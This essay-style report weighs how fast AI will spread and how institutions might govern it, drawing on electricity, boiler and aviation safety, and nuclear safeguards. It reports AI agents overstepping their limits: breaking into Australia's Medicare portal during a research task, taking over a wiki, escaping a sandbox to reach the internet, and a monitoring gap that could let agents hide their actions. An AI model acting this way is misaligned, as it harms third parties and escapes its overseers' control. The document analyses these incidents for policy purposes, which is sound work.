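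Firms are also taking up AI faster than factories took up electric motors. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on an unchanged question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in under five years, whereas motors took about ten years to go from supplying a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery to supplying half. But the comparison favors AI, because the Census counts even occasional users, while the factory figure measures how much of the work motors did.

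In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Electricity showed a similar pattern around 1910, when its use rose without a matching rise in results. The AI pattern has other possible explanations, though. Competition can pass the gains on to customers, and executives may not be able to trace a change in profit to one tool.

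The most telling evidence comes from software development, where AI has gone furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. This could happen if coding took 36% of the time needed to produce a release, with the rest going to steps such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the time per release would fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, and teams would put out 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would add only 56%. The 36% is an assumption chosen to reproduce the result, and the true causes may differ, but any step that AI does not speed up limits the gain in this way.

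The number of downloads did not change, which suggests that demand is a further limit, outside the firm. More releases are worth little unless people want them, just as more cloth would have been worth little to a mill without buyers.

As of 2026, AI seems to meet the first half of the condition that the comparison with electricity depends on, since its use has grown well ahead of its measurable effect on output. It is much less clear whether the complementary investment must also proceed as slowly as it did in factories, and this is the main disagreement about how fast AI will spread.

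### The average adopter and the boldest one

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. In his talk, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure progress, and the obstacles that slow it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
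| Products and applications | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

On this view, fast progress in the first stage does not shorten the later ones. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but in the newsletter's words, "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The newsletter also argues that change feels faster when everyone gets access to a technology at once. People with slow dial-up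 connections had years to get used to the internet, while people now have to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as they hear about it, even if they mostly decide not to.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, and several co-authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, and expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They accept that many institutions are slow, but argue that the boldest adopters will set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. Hospitals need committees, contracts and training to adopt such software, but a doctor can use a chatbot with only a browser, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.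 Because a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, a professional can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys presumably used different questions, and neither measured how often the answer changed a treatment. When the two sides disagree this much about present use, it is hard to test either side's forecast. Alexander and colleagues also doubt that hours of use are the right measure, since one conversation could settle a decision that affects a whole country.

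They name three groups whose adoption of AI matters most: the AI laboratories, which know the technology best and face little regulation; politicians and their staff; and the military. None of these groups has to wait for the average firm to adopt AI. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees reported using AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies.

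Both sides can be right about different quantities. Economy-wide productivity is an average over all firms, weighted by size, so slow firms hold it back. They don't limit the most advanced use of AI at any moment. Electricity had bold adopters too, such as General Electric, which made electrical equipment and ran its own Schenectady plant on group drive by 1892. The average factory took about three more decades to catch up. Electricity's history therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on averages, such as national output or employment, but it doesn't support either side on what the most aggressive users will do.

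Electricity and AI may differ in how the boldest adopters' success affects everyone else, because AI laboratories use AI to build the next AI, whereas General Electric's motors did not design better motors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove the obstacles to its deployment by improving its own design, because those obstacles lie outside the systems, in laws, habits and institutions. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively.

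### Could agents do the reorganising?

To reorganize factories around electric motors, engineers and managers had to work out the new layout, move the machines and retrain the workers, and a limited number of people knew how. Motors could not help with this planning and training, but AI agents can do some of the equivalent work. An agent can read a company's documents, write software that connects two of its systems, test it and draft instructions for the staff. If agents did this work well, AI would supply part of the complementary investment needed to use it, and that investment would become cheaper as AI improved. Firms would still have to change before they benefited from AI, but they could change faster than people could reorganize them.

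There is little direct evidence so far that AI agents are doing the work of fitting AI into businesses. In 2025 OpenAI was sending people called "Forward Deployed Engineers" to do it. They worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and with farmers, on tools such as personalised advice about pesticides. In McKinsey's survey, large companies were scaling up agents, but the share seeing an effect on profits had not increased. Software releases have also lagged behind the growth in code, and the gap should be smaller if agents were already taking over the work around coding.

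In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had not reported how many attempts came before the successful one or checked whether the agents copied existing code. Google had also not published the prompt, the code or the logs. They still counted the result as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But a new operating system has no users or staff to reorganise, so building one is like building an electric factory on an empty site. The hard part of electrification was reorganising the factories that already existed.

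New firms may therefore matter more than old ones. Unit drive spread when the investment boom of the 1920s allowed manufacturers to build new plants, which had no old shafts to work around. Similarly, a start-up that organises its work around AI agents from the start has no old way of working to undo. If such firms take customers from older competitors, an industry can change even if most of its existing companies don't, though new firms still need time to find customers and earn their trust.

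Agents would shorten some delays much more than others. A programmer can let an agent rewrite a small program this afternoon. A hospital that wants to change who signs off a prescription needs agreement from doctors, insurers and regulators, and drafting the proposal faster does not bring that agreement much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the last stage often depends on collective action of this kind, and that the parts of a job AI handles well are often not the ones holding it up. The inference from electricity should therefore weaken first where a person or a small team can authorise the change, and last longest in heavily regulated work. A shorter time between a firm's first purchase of agents and a measurable change in its output would be better evidence of this weakening than growth in the number of users.

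### Slow adoption and misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea, which people sometimes hold, that slow diffusion is reassuring about AI's dangers. In a May 2026 post answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of risk, they wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their forecast about work depends on how long firms take to change, but their view of misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society can prepare for attacks.

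The slow spread of electricity bears on how quickly companies will adopt AI, but not on how quickly criminals will. A criminal who uses AI to find a flaw in a company's software doesn't have to satisfy a regulator or retrain a workforce. The attacker still needs skill and access, and may fail for lack of either, but the forty-year history of the factory motor isn't evidence of how long it takes to get them.

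Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse. The companies, hospitals and utilities that would have to adopt AI for their own defence are organisations with old systems to update and staff to train. If a new capability reaches attackers at once and defenders only after these delays, attackers have the advantage in between. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in testing models before release because it could give defenders time to prepare. Their main proposal is to invest in resilience across society, which they concede governments have so far been reluctant to do.

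## Will institutions adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier technologies?

Governments have often acted after a disaster that they would not pay to prevent. Steam boilers, electric wires and airliners all killed people in their early decades, and each time engineers, insurers and lawmakers studied the accidents and took steps to prevent more. Many people expect the same to happen with AI. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes this as the normal course for a new technology, with regulation catching up after a period of safety chaos, as it did in American meatpacking and coal mining.

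The inference that institutions will adapt to AI because they adapted to earlier technologies depends on four facts about those technologies. People could see the harm when it happened, and investigators could trace it to a cause. Society could recover from any single accident and try again, and accidents recurred slowly enough for people to write rules before the losses became unbearable.

### Boilers, wires and airliners

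American steamboats began exploding in the 1810s, and for years people disagreed about why. One popular theory was that the explosions came from hydrogen that formed when water touched overheated iron. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst test boilers and found ordinary causes, such as excessive pressure and weak plates. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Deaths from steamboat boiler explosions fell from more than a thousand in 1848–1852 to a few hundred in 1854–1858.

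The law did not end the explosions. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which had a hastily patched boiler, blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. It was licensed to carry 376 and had about 2,000 on board. Factory boilers had no federal inspectors. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler law two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states adopted. Rules came slowly even for boilers, and thousands of people died before they were in place.

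Electrical accidents led to rules sooner. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on live wires above a crowd in Manhattan, and the outcry led New York to cut power to much of its street lighting that winter while workers dealt with the overhead lines. Fire insurers had already issued wiring rules in 1881 and charged less to cover buildings that followed them. A national code was issued in 1897. National death records from the period are too patchy to show how much the accident rate fell. A visible accident also does not settle which rule is right. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for banning his competitors' alternating current, although high-voltage overhead lines of either kind were dangerous.

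Aviation made learning from accidents routine. In January and April 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. British engineers put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure, as repeated flights would, until metal fatigue split the cabin. Every manufacturer could use the finding. Airlines began sharing reports of near misses later. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a landing clearance, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same error six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews could report such mistakes with some protection from punishment.

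The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a co-author estimate that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Accident investigation contributed to this decline, as did better engines, radar and pilot training.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with waiting to learn from experience. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know which of its effects will need correcting. By the time they know, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

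Leaded petrol shows how entrenched a technology can become before its harm is established. American companies began selling it in 1923. Fumes in the plants that made the additive killed several workers the next year, and newspapers reported the deaths at once. But the damage that exhaust did to children's brains was gradual and had other possible causes, so researchers took about half a century to establish it. By then refineries and car engines were built around the fuel, and the United States did not finish removing it from road vehicles until 1996. The problem is much milder for boilers, because explosions reveal the danger while there are still few boilers to replace.

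Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Some AI models are much easier to correct than others. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November. Correcting the model before release cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales. Correcting a model that thousands of businesses already relied on would cost far more, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released.

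### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an AI agent on its own systems, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

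| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
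| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The damage was slight. OpenAI says that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and that it found no sign the agent had seen patients' records. The victim noticed nothing for 12 weeks, whereas everyone near an exploding boiler knew about it at once. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old agent runs after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

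Once OpenAI looked, it could trace the harm in detail. An AI developer can keep a record of every command its agent gave, whereas investigators of a burst boiler had to work from bits of metal. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. In late September or early October the company said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day and used AI models, running on some 7,000 dedicated chips, to go through about 50 petabytes of data. By the October hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of unauthorised activity by its agents.

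So AI may be easier to investigate than older technologies, but only for whoever holds the records. OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, before Australia did. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Another case suggests the delay was not a single lapse. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports a company statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

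On 11 August, Australia's cyber agency warned organisations with online services that AI agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by the next day, but the agency did not hear of it for another five weeks.

### Rules, promises and pauses in 2026

Australia's government responded to the breach much as the older cases would suggest. A rapid review made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November ministers said they had accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator, independent tests of models, fast notification of incidents, and perhaps a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by one's own model. The plans came less than five months after the breach, which is quick compared with the 36 years between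 one of the first deadly American steamboat explosions, in 1816, and the law of 1852. But ministers had only announced plans, and the legislation was not due until 2027.

European lawmakers wrote rules for AI without waiting for accidents, then postponed some of those rules. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that these duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Writing rules early avoids the half of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns controlling a technology once it is entrenched, but people still have to specify what compliance means for systems that keep changing. The high-risk categories also describe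 what customers use AI for, so they would probably not have covered an agent that left its assigned task during a developer's own tests.

In the United States, Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, while the federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to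 have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Voluntary rules have worked before. Fire insurers, for example, wrote the first American wiring rules without legal backing. But an insurer that approved bad wiring had to pay for the fire, so it had a reason to be strict. An auditor hired under the accord is paid by the company it audits, and nothing in the published terms makes it pay for a failure. The accord also does not stop a signatory from abandoning its promises if they become expensive. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.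 After 1852, steamboat owners had less reason to fear that safety measures would put them at a disadvantage, because the law applied to their rivals too.

OpenAI has paused training more than once. In August it halted one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during this pause OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

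OpenAI's 11-day investigation found defects and looks much like the Comet inquiry. But OpenAI was investigating itself and decided on its own when the repairs were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

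### Extraordinary intervention or resilience?

Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk rather than jobs. He argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that past patterns don't predict, and that AI is worse in this respect because models develop abilities their makers did not foresee. Dangerous abilities could appear even faster if AI began building better AI. Thompson points out that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets or viruses. He suggests that if AI is abnormal in this way, governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Of the four facts, he doubts that accidents will stay small and that rules can keep up.

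Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on undemonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more extraordinary the measure, the stronger the justification it needs. They think restrictions on access to dangerous AI would not meet this standard because rivals match the most capable models within months. A government that tried to keep the capability out of reach would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

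Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing repairs, while governments did not restrict computers. Anyone could download tools that found flaws far faster than a person could, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, that teenagers could bring down major websites, and that government help might have reduced the damage. They call resilience far less burdensome than strict controls but don't estimate its cost, which would fall largely on schools, hospitals, power companies and small agencies. Kwon gave Australian organisations similar advice in October,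 when he told them to invest more in protecting their websites.

The Medicare breach supports parts of both arguments. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", and the portal's flaw existed before the agent found it. Better maintenance would also have protected the portal against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Yet their second objection to extraordinary measures, that they burden companies for harm done by someone else, does not apply, because OpenAI's own agent did the harm on OpenAI's own systems. A ban on releasing dangerous models, the sort of measure Thompson has in mind, would not have helped, because the model was unreleased. The measures that fit this case are rules for how developers contain and watch their own agents, and a duty to report. These are much milder than controls on who may use AI, and many industries already follow similar rules.

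Whether accidents will stay small is harder to settle. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences of the breach minor and warned that a similar event elsewhere might be more serious. A hundred minor incidents are evidence of how often agents misbehave, but they are a poor guide to the worst an agent could do, especially if later agents are more capable. People learned from boiler accidents partly because the energy in a boiler limited the damage it could do. Nobody has shown a comparable limit for AI. Resilience would reduce the damage from many kinds of accident, but it is the weaker option if one accident could be too large to recover from, because it relies on people being able to try again.

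### When agents act unseen or too fast

The faster accidents recur, the more harm a slow response allows. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens λ times a year, and a fix is in force everywhere T years after the first one. About λT accidents happen in the meantime, so ten a year and a three-year delay give 30. If the number of agents in use doubles each year and accidents double with it, the total is 10 × (2³ − 1)/ln 2, or about 101. With the same growth and a one-year delay, it is about 14. These numbers are only illustrative, but a delay that society could tolerate with boilers may do much more harm with a technology whose use grows quickly.

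T includes the time before anyone notices a problem, which was 54 days in the Medicare case, and the time needed to write a rule. Meanwhile, AI may be shortening the time attackers need. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. These are a politician's round figures, but even if he is wrong by a factor of a hundred, no legislature can respond to individual flaws that quickly. Lawmakers can still set lasting duties, such as keeping complete records, watching agents while they run and being able to stop them. Boiler codes worked in the same way, by specifying how thick every plate had to be.

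Those duties depend on people being able to see what agents do. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, though neither group reported that any agent had done so. If one did, investigators would lose the detailed record that makes AI accidents easier to trace than boiler explosions. Agents that other people run on open-weight models may leave no record with any developer.

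Near-miss reporting faces a similar problem. The AI Incident Database, a public register, has an entry on the Medicare case, but it can list only incidents that somebody has disclosed. Australia's planned rules would give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, much as NASA's system does for pilots. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but a company may not know what its AI agents did last month unless it pays to find out. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach could therefore reward companies for not checking.

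## Is there a controllable input in AI, as fissile material is in nuclear technology?

Rules on reporting accidents, like those Australia is planning, work only if companies notice and disclose what their systems have done. Nuclear inspectors can also count the material that every nuclear bomb has to contain. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often hope that inspectors could similarly work out who could build a dangerous model by tracking where computer chips are.

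Nuclear technology has a controllable input because a weapon needs a scarce, detectable material that few organisations can make. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both elements are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for a bomb, so a bomb-maker needs centrifuges to enrich it. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Inspectors who can account for all of a country's nuclear material therefore know a good deal about whether it is building a weapon, even without seeing its plans.

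### How inspectors count plutonium

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check the declarations. The operator of a plant records what comes in and goes out, and from time to time measures everything on site. The gap between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

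MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what the plant added, Y is what it removed, and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, its books should show 60 kg remaining. If the operator measures 54 kg, the MUF is 6 kg.

Whether 6 kg is alarming depends on the plant. At a site that handles separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. At plants that process powders and liquids, the accounts never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error of 0.2% for an enrichment plant and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant that processes 800 kg between stocktakes, 1% is 8 kg, so a gap of 6 kg could easily be measurement error.

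Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their work to detect the loss of one such quantity. If they tolerate one false alarm in twenty and errors follow a bell curve, they would raise an alarm at the example plant only when the gap exceeded about 13 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would have roughly a three-in-four chance of escaping notice. With a stocktake every quarter, the error falls to 2 kg and inspectors would almost certainly detect the same theft, but a thief who took 2 kg a quarter would again probably escape notice each time. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, take samples and arrive at short notice.

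How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly someone could turn it into bomb parts if it went missing. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The significant quantity is partly a convention. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the experts who proposed the detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. The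 historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects to the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She notes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was.

### What the accounts left out

Accounting can show that declared material is where it should be, but it can't show whether a government has material it never declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In the 1990s inspectors found undeclared material and activities in several countries, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol to help detect them. Countries that accept it let inspectors visit nearly any location, wipe surfaces with a cloth, and test the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium.

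Baker finds no known major failure by the strengthened system, and reports that the secret programmes the older one missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Undiscovered programmes would not appear in this record. Inspectors also depend on tips from intelligence agencies and on mistakes by the states they inspect. Syria said that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited this discrepancy when it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

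India, Israel and Pakistan accept IAEA safeguards only on particular items. The IAEA concluded that those items stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries have nuclear weapons, which they made from material outside those agreements.

Nuclear weapons have still spread much less than people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. Control of material can't fully explain this, because dozens of countries could have made or acquired weapons and chose not to.

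### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons required fissile material both in 1946, when countries failed to agree on controls, and in 1968, when they succeeded. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports several reasons for its failure, including growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and would have had to give up its chance of building one, while the Americans already knew how.

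By 1968 both superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The NPT let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other signatories promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. The bargain was unequal and less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. Röhrlich concludes more generally that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Being able to count a material makes it possible to verify an agreement, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to sign one. Even if chips turned out to be as easy to count as plutonium, the United States and China would still need a reason to let each other count them.

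### Chips in place of uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares compute to uranium. They argue that compute is easier to control than AI developers' other inputs, such as data, algorithms and talented staff. A computer program can spread around the world in an afternoon, but only one user at a time can use a given chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run. Large data centres are hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. The supply chain is also very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only a few firms can design them or build the machines that print them.

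Governments have acted on these facts. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later, President Biden ordered American companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

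Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspector's records should match the stock exactly, without the 1% error of a reprocessing plant. Baker thinks the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying an AI treaty could shrink to a level that countries managed in nuclear arms control. Countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed those of their missile bases, so they might also disclose their data centres. Baker roughly calculates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less.

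Baker's conclusions cover only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker also assumes that engineers can build mechanisms into the chips that show what kind of training took place without exposing a company's secrets. These mechanisms still needed research in 2023. Governments would also have to start with a small inspection system and expand it, as they did with nuclear safeguards, which at first covered only research reactors.

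Chips are also harder to police than uranium and plutonium because they don't emit radiation or leave behind particles that a cloth wiped over an empty room could pick up. Sastry and colleagues write that a government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer. Even finding a data centre would not reveal what its computers are doing, because most also run ordinary workloads.

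The more important difference is that a bomb contains its plutonium, while a trained model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. Inspectors who find every chip in a country may still miss a finished model, because it is a file that its owner can copy to another country. Counting chips can therefore limit who trains a large model, but not who has one once its weights have been released or leaked.

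### How a compute threshold erodes

Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1977. The same is not true of 10²⁶ operations, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ,

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. Nobody knows g exactly, so the table below tries two values. It assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that training achieves 40% of that speed, and that each chip with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts.

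| | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government sets the threshold | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 41 megawatts |
| Three years later, if g = 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,200 | 1.5 megawatts |
| Three years later, if g = 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

The training run initially needs an industrial site that shows up in satellite images and electricity permits. Three years later it needs only a modest server hall, or perhaps one large room. Disputed estimates of the significant quantity of plutonium differ by a factor of two, whereas the amount of compute that matters would have fallen by a factor of 27 or 216.

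A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest new models after three years would use 64 times the threshold, so the rule would cover many models far behind the leaders. With g = 3, it would also miss any new model that reached the targeted capability with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

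Baker suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve. That would keep the dangerous capability within the rule, but regulators would have to watch far more organisations. About 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Inspectors could visit all of them, but could hardly visit every university and company that owns 150 chips. Sastry and colleagues also warn that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that someone might find a cheap way to improve an existing model drastically.

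### Is there a bottleneck?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon depends on enriched uranium, "a physical bottleneck that is genuinely hard to get around", and that AI has no equivalent. They say developers everywhere know the core techniques, so rivals soon catch up with the best models. They consider US export controls on chips a modest and defensible way to keep a lead in innovation, but far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. They also worry about depending on a single barrier, because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove it.

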